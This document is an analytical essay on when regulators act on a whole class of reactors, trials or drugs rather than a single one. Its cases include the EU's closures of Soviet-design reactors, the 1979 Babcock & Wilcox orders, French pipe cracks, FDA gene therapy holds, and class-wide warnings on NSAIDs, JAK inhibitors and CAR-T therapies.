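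The candidate countries mainly complained that the EU judged reactors by their original design, although their owners had since upgraded them. Slovakia had recently completed a major refurbishment of Bohunice V1, adding new emergency cooling and modern controls. Bulgaria closed Kozloduy 3 and 4 under protest. They were the most modern VVER-440/230s on the EU's list and, according to the World Nuclear Association, close in specification to the VVER-440/213, which the EU accepted. Bulgaria cited later international reviews, including a 2002 International Atomic Energy Agency mission, as evidence that its upgrades had worked.

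In October 2000, WENRA reached different verdicts on plants of the same design. The table lists these verdicts alongside each reactor's closure date and the Court of Auditors' date for the end of its design life.

| Reactor | Design | WENRA's verdict in 2000 | Closed | End of design life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kozloduy 1 and 2, Bulgaria | VVER-440/230 | Not acceptable | December 2002 | 2004 and 2005 |
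| Kozloduy 3 and 4, Bulgaria | VVER-440/230 | Not acceptable | December 2006 | 2011 |
| Ignalina 1, Lithuania | RBMK | Could not realistically reach Western levels | December 2004 | 2013 |
| Ignalina 2, Lithuania | RBMK | Could not realistically reach Western levels | December 2009 | 2017 |
| Bohunice V1 unit 1, Slovakia | VVER-440/230 | Should reach Western levels if one problem could be solved | December 2006 | 2008 |
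| Bohunice V1 unit 2, Slovakia | VVER-440/230 | Should reach Western levels if one problem could be solved | December 2008 | 2010 |

The main safety question at Bohunice was whether the structure around the reactor could withstand a large pipe break. Kozloduy had the same problem, but its upgrades were also at least three years behind and short of money. None of Bulgaria's reactors had a full safety analysis report, and the Bulgarian regulator lacked independence and staff. Most of these extra failings concerned the owner and the regulator, so they were not reasons to condemn the design.

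WENRA expected the later VVERs to match Western reactors of the same age if their owners completed the upgrades. Two VVER-440/213s at Bohunice and two VVER-1000s at Kozloduy therefore kept running next to the closed units. The VVER-440/213s at Dukovany in the Czech Republic, Paks in Hungary and Mochovce in Slovakia also kept running.

Design type was a sound basis for closing RBMK reactors because they all shared the same basic core and cooling circuit, although they varied so much that a 1994 international review called for a separate safety study of each. WENRA also doubted that Ignalina could be brought up to standard even after extensive improvements.

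The case for closing every VVER-440/230 was weaker. WENRA thought owners could remove most of the safety concerns, at considerable expense, and that the reactor's slow heating partly made up for the lack of a Western containment. It noted that western European countries used a similar argument to justify gas-cooled reactors without such containments. The EU had no nuclear safety standards of its own, as RFE/RL pointed out, which made the charge of a double standard harder to answer.

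The best argument for closing Bohunice V1 anyway was that a core melt there might release more radioactive material than one at a Western plant. A Western containment can limit the release in many core-melt accidents, even though its designers did not plan for them. The structure around a VVER-440/230 depends on equipment that keeps its internal pressure low, and that equipment might not survive such an accident.

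The EU also had practical reasons to judge reactors by design type. WENRA had not assessed each plant's safety in detail, and the available estimates of accident risk were too uneven to compare. Judging reactors one by one would have meant relying on national regulators, including Bulgaria's, and reopening the decision after every upgrade. But Bulgaria reformed its regulator in 2003, and WENRA's verdict on Kozloduy 3 and 4 was six years old by the time they closed. New evidence could have changed a verdict on those two reactors, but it could not change their design type.

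### The price of closing early

The eight reactors together lost 36 years of operation relative to their design lives, 17 of those years at Ignalina. The true loss may be greater, because many owners run reactors beyond their design lives.

Lithuania had the most to lose, because Ignalina supplied about 80% of its electricity, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Closing the two units five years apart gave the country some time to prepare, but Lithuania depended heavily on imported electricity once the second unit stopped.

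The EU recognised that the closures were an exceptional burden and set aside €2.85 billion for the three countries for 1999–2013, almost half of it for Ignalina. About 60% of the money paid out by the end of 2010 went on decommissioning, and the rest on softening the effects of closure, for example by modernising power supplies and saving energy. The Court of Auditors complained that the Commission had set up this funding without comprehensively evaluating what was needed.

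The total EU contribution was due to reach €3.8 billion by 2020. In 2016 the auditors estimated that decommissioning would cost at least €5.7 billion, or about double that with final disposal of the waste. They also found that Lithuania was €1.6 billion short and did not expect to finish until 2038.

Only part of this bill is a cost of the halt, because the owners would have had to dismantle the reactors eventually. Early closure brought that work forward and took away years of electricity sales that could have helped pay for it.

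### Why Russia kept the same designs

According to the World Nuclear Association, 11 RBMKs and four early VVERs in Russia and one early VVER in Armenia were still running after the last of the EU closures. Russia upgraded its old reactors and extended the lives of many of them. The first of those RBMKs to close, Leningrad 1, ran until December 2018.

The EU's safety concerns applied to these reactors too, and Chernobyl had shown that fallout crosses borders. But Russia was not applying to join the EU, so the EU could not demand closure in return for something Russia wanted as much as the candidate countries wanted membership. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *EU decides nuclear policy for candidate countries*, the Commission concentrated on carrying out closure agreements in the candidate countries, while it sought closer cooperation in the former Soviet states outside the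 accession process.

In 1995 Ukraine agreed to close the rest of the Chernobyl plant by 2000 in return for Western help with its energy sector and with the shelter over the destroyed reactor. The last unit stopped in December 2000, more than 14 years after the accident. Armenia shut both of its reactors after an earthquake, but restarted one in 1995 and kept it running despite calls from abroad to close it, because the country depended on its electricity.

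The EU's leverage therefore mattered more than the danger in determining which RBMKs closed early. WENRA considered Ignalina's safety documentation much better than that of any other RBMK plant, yet Ignalina closed while Russian reactors with poorer documentation kept running.

### The Babcock & Wilcox orders of 1979

After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, American regulators decided which reactors to close based on who had made them. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators had stopped, a relief valve had stuck open, and operators had misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the core melted. Babcock & Wilcox had built the reactor, which was a pressurized water design.

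The day after the accident began, a Pennsylvania campaign group petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to suspend the licences of all pressurized water reactors. The group believed the accident had invalidated the reactors' safety evaluations, according to the NRC's *Suspension of All Operating Licenses* (1979). Other critics wanted every American nuclear plant shut. Opponents of a shutdown replied that most plants had relatively good safety records and that the country needed the electricity for the summer, Time's *Nixing Nukes* reported.

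The NRC settled on the Babcock & Wilcox reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) listed nine in operation, including the two at Three Mile Island. A technical reason for singling out this design was that its steam generators hold comparatively little water and boil dry quickly if the supply fails, which leaves operators less time to react than in other makers' plants.

In May 1979 the NRC issued orders for the seven reactors at other sites. The owners had already agreed to shut them down, so the orders largely made those promises binding. Before restarting the reactors, the owners had to make the water supply to the steam generators more reliable, add automatic shutdowns and train operators to handle small leaks. Within about two months, all seven had permission to restart. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island stayed shut down until 1985.

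Plants with reactors from makers other than Babcock & Wilcox also had confusing control rooms, poor training and relief valves that could stick. The NRC required changes at those plants to address these problems but let them keep running. It could therefore keep the halt short and narrow without assuming that other plants were safe.

### Cracks in France's newest reactors

In France, a fault turned out to affect more than one reactor design. EDF runs all of the country's reactors, which numbered 56 in 2021, and had them built in a few standard series. In autumn 2021, during a ten-yearly inspection, EDF found cracks in emergency cooling pipes at Civaux 1, one of the four reactors in the newest series, the N4. The cause was stress corrosion, in which metal under strain slowly cracks in contact with hot water.

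By the end of 2021, all four N4 reactors were shut down. In January 2022 EDF confirmed the same problem at Penly 1, which belongs to an older series of 1,300-megawatt reactors, so stopping the N4s alone was no longer enough.

EDF traced most of the cracking to the layout of the pipes, which let water at different temperatures settle in layers and strain the metal. The N4s shared this weakness with 12 of the 20 reactors of 1,300 megawatts. The 900-megawatt reactors were much less susceptible, but they were the oldest in the fleet, so an age limit like Germany's would have stopped them before the reactors more prone to cracking.

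Neither EDF nor the French regulator stopped the whole fleet. EDF reviewed old inspection records, shut down the most suspect reactors first and checked others during planned stops. Even so, its French nuclear output fell 23%, from about 361 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 279 in 2022, and France imported more electricity than it exported for the first time in over 40 years. Stress corrosion caused only part of the drop. At the low point in late August 2022, 32 reactors were off, but many were undergoing ordinary maintenance, some of it delayed by the pandemic.

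A standardised fleet can lose a large share of its output to one fault. France was fortunate that the cracks were concentrated in 16 reactors. Its 32 reactors of the 900-megawatt design made up almost half of its nuclear capacity, so a serious fault in all of them could have forced the regulator to choose between running reactors with a known defect and risking power cuts. But standard designs also made the cracks easier to deal with, because once EDF found a crack in one reactor, it knew where to look in others and could reuse the repair.

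Pipe layout still did not predict every crack. In early 2023 EDF disclosed a crack through most of the wall of a pipe at Penly 1, in a line it had thought unlikely to crack. Workers had repaired the weld there during construction, and the repair had probably left extra strain in the metal.

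## When does the FDA halt one sponsor's trial, and when every trial of a kind?

In January 2003 the FDA halted about 27 American gene therapy trials because two children in a Paris trial had developed leukaemia. It knew of no such case among the American patients. After most other deaths and cancers in gene therapy trials, the agency has halted only trials run by the sponsor concerned.

### What a clinical hold stops

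The rules for stopping a trial are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010). When the FDA puts a proposed trial on hold, nobody may receive the drug. When it puts a running trial on hold, the sponsor may not enrol new patients and should take current ones off the drug, unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. In gene therapy, a hold mainly affects new patients, because doctors cannot remove a gene already in a patient's cells.

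The FDA can hold an early trial on any of five grounds:

- Participants face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury".
- The investigators are not qualified.
- The brochure that informs investigators about the drug is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
- The application contains too little information to assess the risks.
- The drug is for a life-threatening disease, and the trial excludes men or women who have it because they could still have children.

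The FDA can also halt later, larger trials if their design clearly cannot meet the study's aims. The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives examples of faults that don't involve an injury to a patient, such as a harmful impurity or a plan to dose everyone at once with a product that might cause a sudden reaction.

The FDA has the most freedom over how many trials to halt when its ground is unreasonable risk. The wording of that ground does not require the harm to have occurred in the sponsor's own trial, so the evidence can come from a competitor, an animal study or a hospital abroad.

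Each hold order applies to only one sponsor's application and need not cover every trial under it. When the FDA wrote the rule in 1987, someone objected that it would be unreasonable to halt a study with six investigators because one of them was unqualified. The agency agreed that it would ordinarily stop only that investigator's part, and it promised to name the affected studies in every order (FDA, *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*). A hold can also be partial, stopping only some of the work, such as one dose level.

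Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, the FDA first tries to settle the problem with the sponsor. It can then impose a hold on the trial by telephone, and it has up to 30 days to explain its reasons in writing. In 1987, companies asked for 48 hours' notice before a safety hold. The FDA refused to promise any fixed notice, because a trial can start 30 days after the sponsor applies and can then change direction without warning to the agency.

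To end a hold, the sponsor must answer every point the FDA has raised. The FDA then has 30 days to reply, a deadline it attributes to an act of Congress. The trial must stay on hold even if the FDA misses that deadline. The sponsor has no deadline, although the FDA may declare an application inactive after a year on hold. In practice, the length of a hold depends on how quickly the sponsor can find an answer, which in a class-wide hold may come from another sponsor's trial.

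### Who can see the evidence

The FDA receives safety reports from every sponsor, so it can look for problems across a whole class of products. No company can do this, since the agency keeps trade secrets in applications confidential and each sponsor sees only its own data and whatever others choose to publish. In January 2003, for example, the FDA could check the reports from all American trials with retroviral vectors and establish that none had described a leukaemia caused by the treatment.

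The same secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to question a wide hold. The FDA did not publish a list of the 27 trials, according to CBS News' *U.S. Suspends 27 Gene Therapy Trials*. A sponsor under such a hold can show that its own patients are well, but it cannot easily show that its product differs from others it has never examined.

Gene therapy was more open than most fields. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, had an advisory committee that discussed risky trials in public. Alain Fischer, who led the Paris trial, shared his results with regulators and other researchers while he was still treating the sick children.

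### From three trials to thirty

The children in Paris had X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency (X-SCID), an inherited disease that leaves a child without working immune cells. Untreated children die of infections in their first year. A bone marrow transplant can cure the disease, but many children have no well-matched donor.

Fischer's team took stem cells from each child's bone marrow and exposed them to a retroviral vector, a modified mouse virus that carried a working copy of the missing gene. They then returned the cells to the child. A retrovirus inserts its genes into the cell's chromosomes, so every descendant of an altered stem cell inherits the new gene. Nine of the 11 children developed a working immune system.

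A boy treated at one month old in a French gene therapy trial developed an unusual leukaemia almost three years later. The news became public in autumn 2002, and the FDA put on hold the three American trials most similar to the French one. It let other gene therapy trials continue, as BioCentury's *Gene therapy SCIDs* (2002) reported.

It was reasonable to argue at that point that the boy was a special case, since two of his relatives had also had cancer at an early age. On 10 October the FDA's outside advisers urged it to let the three trials resume. Maher reports in *Gene Therapy Trials Hit Obstacle* that the risk seemed to them too low to justify depriving patients of a treatment that worked. The FDA agreed, provided that sponsors revised their consent forms and watched for early signs of leukaemia. None of the trials had restarted when the second case appeared.

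The FDA learned of that case on 20 December, according to Science (2003). Fischer had asked colleagues to keep it confidential until he had spoken to the families. On 14 January, 25 days later, the FDA announced a hold on all active trials that used retroviral vectors to put genes into blood stem cells, whatever the disease. This halted about 27 more trials with several hundred participants, some of them cancer patients. Including the three already stopped, the total came to 30 of the roughly 200 gene therapy trials under way in the United States, by BioWorld's count.

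Philip Noguchi, who ran the FDA's gene therapy office, told reporters he saw no evidence of actual risk to patients in the 27 trials (Pollack, 2003, *Gene Therapy Trials Halted*). He defended the hold as prudent because "there are things going on here that we really don't understand".

### What the second case proved

In both boys the vector had landed in or beside LMO2, a gene that can cause leukaemia when it is active in the wrong cells. In February 2003 Christof von Kalle, who analysed the boys' cells, told the NIH's advisory committee that he estimated about one insertion in 100,000 would fall close enough to LMO2 to switch it on (NIH, *Minutes of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee*, 2003). Each child received millions of altered cells, so 500 to 1,000 of them might have carried such an insertion.

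His estimate also shows why a second case changed many minds. Each altered cell carried about one copy of the vector. If the second boy's leukaemia had been unrelated to his treatment, the chance of finding that copy next to the same gene would have been about one in 100,000. The committee concluded that gene transfer was a cause of both cancers.

It was still unclear which trials shared the danger. If the vector alone was to blame, every trial that used it on long-lived cells was suspect. Naomi Rosenberg, a virologist, told the committee that a cell has perhaps 200 genes that can promote cancer, and that about one insertion in 15,000 might set off a tumour.

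The other possibility was that the vector was dangerous only in combination with this gene and disease. The gene in the Paris trial helps immune cells grow, so altered cells multiplied in a body with almost no competing cells. An insertion near LMO2 was clearly not enough by itself. If each child had received hundreds of cells with that insertion, far more than two children should have fallen ill by then, and a third child had two insertions near LMO2 with no sign of trouble. If this explanation was correct, the original hold on three trials was already about right.

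The FDA drew its boundary between these two answers. It halted trials for every disease, but only those using blood stem cells, which keep dividing for years. Other bodies considered the same two boys' cases and set different boundaries.

| Who acted | When | What they stopped or restricted |
|---|---|---|
| German regulator and expert commission | September 2002 | All treatment with cells altered by retroviruses |
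| FDA | Autumn 2002 | The three American trials most like the French one |
| FDA | January 2003 | All trials using retroviruses in blood stem cells |
| NIH, as advice | January 2003 | All trials using retroviruses in blood-forming or blood cells |
| NIH committee, as advice | February 2003 | X-SCID trials only |

Germany imposed the broadest halt on the least evidence. After a meeting on 17 September 2002, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut (2002), which regulates gene therapy there, announced that no more patients should receive such cells until further notice. Its evidence was one sick child and a German experiment in which mice developed leukaemia after retroviral gene transfer. In February 2003, German experts reviewed the trials individually. They let a trial with donor immune cells continue, attached conditions to trials in HIV and arthritis, and kept a trial for another inherited immune disease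 on hold.

The NIH's advice covered more trials than the FDA's order because, when officials wrote the advice, nobody had established that stem cells were the source of the cancer. The advice had no legal force, but hospitals took it seriously. Carl June stopped an HIV trial that used mature immune cells, even though by then such cells had been followed for hundreds of patient-years without a single case of leukaemia. A review board at the National Cancer Institute put off a decision on a trial for advanced melanoma, although its patients typically had less than a year to live and a leukaemia that takes three years to develop was a minor consideration for them.

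### How the retroviral holds ended

The FDA offered exemptions from the first day of the wider hold. In a statement reprinted in Third World Network's *US Suspends Gene Therapy Trials* (2003), the agency said it would consider requests involving fatal or life-threatening diseases with no viable alternative treatment. Sponsors had to tell old and new participants about the two French cases and monitor them for leukaemia.

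On 10 February the NIH committee voted 10 to 0 to restrict X-SCID trials to children whose transplants had failed or who had no suitable donor. It found too little evidence to stop any other retroviral trials. Unlike the committee, the FDA could order a halt, and it kept its hold in place until its own advisers met on 28 February.

Tufts Journal's *Gene therapy* reported that those advisers voted 19 to 1 to let trials in blood stem cells proceed where patients had no acceptable alternative. They unanimously wanted the X-SCID trials to wait another 18 months to two years, with exceptions for children who would otherwise die. The chairman, Daniel Salomon, chose that period because the first cancers had taken about as long to appear. The panel recommended looser restrictions for ADA-SCID, a related disease in which a different gene is missing, according to California Healthline's *FDA Panel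 Recommends ‘Severely Restricted’ Participation in Gene Therapy Trials*.

The FDA eased the hold in April 2003, so it was at its widest for about three months (*DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*). When a third French child developed leukaemia in 2005, the agency suspended three gene therapy trials for severe immunodeficiency (California Healthline's *FDA Suspends Gene Therapy Experiments After Cancers Reported*).

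Later results supported a boundary somewhere between the two the FDA had tried. Six of the 20 X-SCID patients treated in Paris and London developed leukaemia 2 to 14 years after treatment, according to *IL2RG-related immunodeficiencies*, a medical review. *Gammaretroviral Vectors* describes similar complications in trials for two other inherited immune diseases, chronic granulomatous disease and Wiskott-Aldrich syndrome. The FDA had therefore been right to suspect trials for other diseases before any of their patients fell ill.

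But the vector's risk differed between diseases. *Gene therapy for PIDs* lists 40 patients with ADA-SCID who received retroviral gene therapy in Italy, Britain and the United States, and none had a serious adverse event. If their risk had been the same as in X-SCID, the chance of no leukaemia among 40 patients would have been less than one in a million. Some cancers take more than a decade to appear, so the true difference in risk may be smaller, but it is too large to be due to chance.

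A wide hold with quick exemptions therefore seems better than either a long class-wide halt or not extending the hold to other trials. The FDA had time to separate the trials in three months, and monitoring could continue after they resumed. The permanent remedy was to change the viral vector. In the X-SCID cases, a strong genetic switch at the ends of the virus had activated neighbouring genes, so researchers developed versions without it.

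### Painkillers that shared a target

The FDA imposed another class-wide hold in 2010, on drugs that block nerve growth factor, a protein that makes nerves more sensitive to pain. Pfizer, Regeneron and Johnson & Johnson were each testing an antibody against it. That June the FDA stopped Pfizer's osteoarthritis trials because some patients' joints had deteriorated so quickly that they needed replacements. It then extended the hold to most other uses of Pfizer's drug. After a case of bone death in a joint in another company's programme, it extended the hold to the competing antibodies by the end of the year.

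These antibodies differed in structure and came from different factories, but they all relieved pain by blocking nerve growth factor. If blocking it damaged joints, no manufacturer could remove the danger without also removing the pain relief. That made the case for a class-wide hold simpler than it had been for retroviruses, where the gene and the disease also mattered.

In March 2012 FDA advisers voted 21 to 0 to let development continue with precautions. Data from several companies suggested that the damage was more common at high doses and in patients who also took ordinary anti-inflammatory painkillers. The FDA lifted the hold that year but soon restricted the trials again because of nerve changes in animals, and the companies could not fully resume until 2015.

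The trials resumed with lower doses and limits on other painkillers, which reduced the joint damage but did not eliminate it. In March 2021 another advisory panel voted 19 to 1 that Pfizer's plan for managing the risk was inadequate, and Pfizer and its partner Eli Lilly abandoned the drug later that year. The later trials confirmed that the FDA had been right about the shared danger. They also produced the evidence behind the advisers' vote, which no one could have collected if the 2010 hold had been permanent.

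### One sponsor at a time

The FDA had taken a much narrower approach in 1999, when Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with an inherited liver disease, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The trial used an adenovirus, a type of virus that normally causes colds, to deliver the gene. Other sponsors were also using adenoviruses. The trial stopped at once, and the FDA later put a hold on all trials run by the university's gene therapy institute.

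The FDA's reasons were mostly about the team's conduct. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab*, the FDA found that the team had failed to halt the study and notify the agency after two earlier patients had severe toxic reactions. The team had also been slow to report the deaths of two monkeys in a similar study. In its *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing (NOOH)* (2002), the FDA accused the institute's head, James Wilson, of repeated and deliberate violations.

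A sponsor's misconduct is a good reason to halt all of its trials, but a poor reason to halt its competitors' trials. The FDA allowed Introgen to continue its own adenovirus trials, which the company's chief medical officer credited to its safety data. But the vector had also contributed to the death by provoking a violent immune reaction, a danger that existed even when sponsors followed the rules. The failures at Pennsylvania also exposed a weakness in the FDA's overview of the class, because the agency can compare only what sponsors report.

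Bluebird bio's holds in 2021 are a better test of whether vectors of one type share a risk. The company used lentiviral vectors, which derive from HIV and also insert themselves into chromosomes. In February it suspended its sickle cell trials after a patient developed leukaemia. The FDA placed them on hold, while other companies' lentiviral trials continued. Tests found the vector in the cancer cells, but in a gene with no known role in leukaemia, and the FDA lifted the hold in June.

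In August the FDA halted bluebird's trial for a fatal brain disease in boys, because a patient had developed a bone marrow disorder that the vector had probably caused. This vector contained a strong genetic switch taken from a mouse retrovirus. It was therefore more like the Paris vector, in the feature that mattered, than like bluebird's sickle cell vector, which lacked the switch. A hold on all of bluebird's products, or on all lentiviral vectors, would also have covered vectors without that switch.

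### Did the narrow holds on AAV go wrong?

Adeno-associated virus (AAV) is now a common vector for treating muscles and other organs directly. It mostly stays outside the chromosomes, so cancer is a smaller concern than with retroviruses. The main danger is the high dose needed to reach muscles throughout the body. Doctors may infuse more than 100 trillion virus particles per kilogram of body weight, which can injure the liver or provoke the immune system.

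In 2020 three boys with a rare muscle disease died after receiving a high dose in a trial by Audentes, a subsidiary of Astellas. The FDA put the trial on hold, then let it resume at less than half the dose. A fourth boy died in 2021 after receiving the lower dose. That December a teenager died in Pfizer's trial for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and the FDA put that programme on hold too.

In 2025, three patients died of liver failure after receiving Sarepta's gene therapies. Two were teenagers who could no longer walk and had received its Duchenne treatment, which was already on sale. The third was an adult in a trial for another type of muscular dystrophy. In July the FDA put Sarepta's trials for that type, which includes several diseases, on hold. The therapies in those trials used the same viral shell as the Duchenne product, so the hold covered one company's vector across several diseases.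 Competitors using other AAV shells continued their Duchenne trials.

These cases differed in the viral shells and genes the companies used, and several of the boys in the Audentes trial had liver problems before treatment. Body weight also mattered, because a dose set per kilogram gives a heavy teenager many times more virus than an infant. No manufacturing fault shared by the companies explained the deaths.

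The dose was the strongest reason to suspect a shared cause. A temporary hold on every trial above 100 trillion particles per kilogram would have covered all three companies' products. But the approved dose of Zolgensma, an AAV treatment that keeps infants with spinal muscular atrophy alive, is slightly above that limit, so dose alone does not separate acceptable treatments from unacceptable ones. A hold on all AAV trials would also have covered eye treatments that use a tiny fraction of that dose.

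The later deaths suggest that the FDA took too narrow a view after 2021 by treating each death as one sponsor's problem, since patients had by then died at similarly high doses in two companies' trials. They do not show that the FDA should have stopped the whole class. It could have paused high-dose treatment of older and heavier patients across all sponsors until each sponsor had shown how it would detect and treat liver injury. Only the FDA had the confidential data needed to decide which doses and patients such a pause should cover.

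## When does a danger found in one marketed drug lead to action on its class?

When the FDA learns of a danger in a drug on sale, it can require a boxed warning, the most prominent warning on a US drug label, instead of removing the drug from the market. Regulators often combine the two responses by removing one drug and warning about others in its class. The FDA did this in 2005 with a class of painkillers, after Merck withdrew one of them, Vioxx.

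### The trial that ended Vioxx

Vioxx (rofecoxib) was a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), a class that includes ibuprofen and naproxen. Long-term use of these drugs can cause serious bleeding in the stomach and gut. Vioxx, Celebrex (celecoxib) and Bextra (valdecoxib) were meant to reduce that danger by acting mainly on COX-2, an enzyme involved in inflammation, and much less on COX-1, which helps protect the stomach.

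An early trial called VIGOR compared Vioxx with naproxen in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Vioxx roughly halved serious gut damage, but patients who took it had more heart attacks, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of the drugs' history. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. The investigators suggested that naproxen was protective.

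A later trial, APPROVe, compared Vioxx with a placebo in 2,586 patients who had already had growths in the colon, to test whether the drug could prevent new ones. Patients on Vioxx had 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events, and those on placebo had 26, according to *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide in September 2004.

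More than 80 million people had taken Vioxx by then. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* applies the trial's excess of 16 events per 1,000 patients to all of them to get a possible 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events. That estimate is probably much too high, because many users took the drug for far less time than the trial's patients, and in APPROVe the two groups' event rates began to differ only after about 18 months.

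### Why Bextra went and Celebrex stayed

In February 2005 the FDA asked 32 outside advisers about the three drugs. They agreed unanimously that all three increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes, but a majority still wanted each drug to be available. The FDA explained its own decisions in a memo by Jenkins and Seligman (2005), *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*.

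| Drug | Main evidence of heart risk | Advisers' vote on keeping it on sale | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx | About twice the placebo rate in APPROVe | Narrowly in favour | Already withdrawn by Merck |
| Celebrex | 2.5 to 3.4 times the placebo rate in one trial, 1.1 times in a nearly identical one | 31 to 1 in favour | Stayed, with a boxed warning |
| Bextra | About twice the placebo rate just after heart surgery; no long-term trials | 17 to 13 in favour, 2 abstentions | FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw it |
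| Older prescription NSAIDs | Almost no long-term placebo trials | No vote | Stayed, with a boxed warning |

The FDA singled out Bextra for removal because it caused rare, sometimes fatal skin reactions, apparently more often than the other COX-2 drugs did. The agency had reports of seven deaths, doctors could not predict which patients were in danger, and no study had shown any advantage that might make up for this risk. Jenkins and Seligman could not rank the three drugs by heart risk, and they wrote that Bextra's heart risk would not have justified removing it.

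The rheumatologists among the advisers wanted to keep Bextra and let doctors and patients weigh the risks. Many doctors believed that patients respond differently to different NSAIDs, although no controlled trial had confirmed it. The FDA accepted this as a reason to keep a range of NSAIDs on sale, but more than 20 others remained, so patients lost little without Bextra. Toradol, another NSAID, already had a boxed warning but stayed on sale because it was the only one available by injection for pain.

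The FDA extended the heart warning to older NSAIDs based on indirect evidence. In large trials, patients taking a COX-2 drug (Celebrex or a similar experimental drug) had about as many heart attacks and strokes as patients taking the older painkillers ibuprofen or diclofenac. If the COX-2 drugs were more dangerous than a placebo and the older drugs were no safer than the COX-2 drugs, at least some of the older ones were probably dangerous too. A warning on Celebrex alone might have encouraged patients to switch to ibuprofen in the false belief that it was safe.

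The FDA made exceptions where it had evidence. It exempted aspirin from the warning because long trials had shown that aspirin prevents heart attacks in some patients. It let low-dose ibuprofen and naproxen remain available without a prescription because short trials had shown no sign of the danger.

The later PRECISION trial supported the decision to treat Celebrex like related painkillers. Pfizer's ten-year study found Celebrex's heart risk comparable to that of naproxen and ibuprofen, as Pink Sheet's *Celebrex PRECISION Trial* reports. FDA advisers backed a label change but worried about how many patients had dropped out. When patients stop taking their assigned drugs, real differences between the drugs become harder to detect. Because the trial compared the three painkillers only with each other, it also could not show that any of them is as safe as a placebo.

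### When comparisons clear the rest of the class

The FDA could use reports of skin reactions to compare Bextra with related drugs because these reactions are so rare that even a few reports stand out. Heart attacks are common, so doctors seldom suspect a painkiller when a patient has one, and a modest increase doesn't show up in their reports. Jenkins and Seligman therefore refused to treat the older drugs' decades of use as evidence that they were safe for the heart.

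Rare injuries also explain why two other drugs were withdrawn without the rest of their classes. Bayer withdrew the cholesterol drug cerivastatin in 2001 after deaths from rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can destroy the kidneys. Every statin can occasionally cause it, but doctors had reported far more fatal cases per prescription with cerivastatin than with other statins. Large trials had also shown that several of the others prevented heart attacks, so removing the whole class would probably have caused many deaths.

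The diabetes drug troglitazone left the US market in 2000 because it caused liver failure. By then two other drugs in its class, rosiglitazone and pioglitazone, were on sale, and early evidence suggested that they controlled blood sugar about as well with much less danger to the liver. So the FDA could remove troglitazone without depriving patients of the whole class.

Comparisons based on doctors' reports are crude, since by one estimate more than 90% of serious reactions go unreported. They still work if doctors report about the same share of reactions to each drug in the class, but they can mislead if publicity about one drug prompts doctors to report more of its cases.

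### Warnings for drugs that nobody had tested

In 2021 the FDA extended a warning from one arthritis drug to two others, although it had no comparable evidence about either. The three drugs are JAK inhibitors, which suppress the immune system by blocking enzymes called Janus kinases. When the FDA approved the first of them, tofacitinib, in 2012, it required its maker, Pfizer, to run a large safety trial.

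The trial assigned 4,362 patients to one of two doses of tofacitinib or to a TNF blocker, an older type of arthritis drug. All were at least 50 and had at least one risk factor for heart disease. Over a median of four years, heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths were 33% more frequent on tofacitinib, and cancers were 48% more frequent (FDA, 2021). The cardiovascular data were also compatible with anything from a 9% decrease to a 94% increase. But the trial was meant to rule out an increase of more than 80%, and it could not do so for either danger.

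Nobody had run a similar trial of the other two drugs, baricitinib and upadacitinib. The FDA reasoned that they might carry similar risks because they work in the same way. It put the new boxed warning on all three and limited their approved uses to patients for whom TNF blockers had failed or caused intolerable side effects. This restriction went further than a warning but was less than a halt.

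An objection to treating the drugs alike is that they block the four Janus kinases to different degrees, so a danger that depends on one enzyme could be much smaller with another drug. The FDA did not rely on mechanism alone. It left out two other JAK inhibitors, ruxolitinib and fedratinib, because they treat blood disorders and needed different label changes.

Even so, the FDA was probably right to warn about the untested drugs. If only tofacitinib had carried the warning, doctors might have switched patients to drugs that looked safer only because nobody had checked. Completing the trial would also have put Pfizer at a disadvantage. The warning gave the other manufacturers a reason to test their own drugs, since good results might get it removed.

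### One warning for six cancer therapies

Regulators had reports of harm from most CAR T-cell therapies, but few cases in total. These therapies treat some blood cancers with the patient's own T cells, a type of immune cell. A viral vector adds a gene that makes the cells attack the cancer. The vectors insert themselves into chromosomes, as the one in the Paris gene therapy trial did, so regulators had always thought the treated cells might turn cancerous.

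By the end of 2023 the FDA knew of 22 T-cell cancers among more than 27,000 American patients treated with CAR-T therapies, according to *Peripheral T cell lymphoma following CD19-targeted chimeric antigen receptor T cell therapy*. In January 2024 it told the makers of all six approved therapies to add a boxed warning. Four days later it changed the wording for one of them, Tecartus, so that the label would still warn of the danger but no longer state that cancers had occurred with Tecartus itself, according to BioSpace's *Gilead’s Tecartus Gets Slight Reprieve on FDA List of CAR-T Boxed Warnings* (2024). This was a sensible compromise, because doctors could see which part of the warning rested on inference.

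European regulators also concluded that the danger was a class effect. *Secondary malignancy of T-cell origin after CAR T-cell therapy* (Berg, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) describes 38 cases among about 42,500 patients, or roughly one in 1,000. One of the six products had no cases, but that was weak evidence of its safety, because a product with a true rate of one in 1,000 has about a 37% chance of causing no cases among 1,000 patients.

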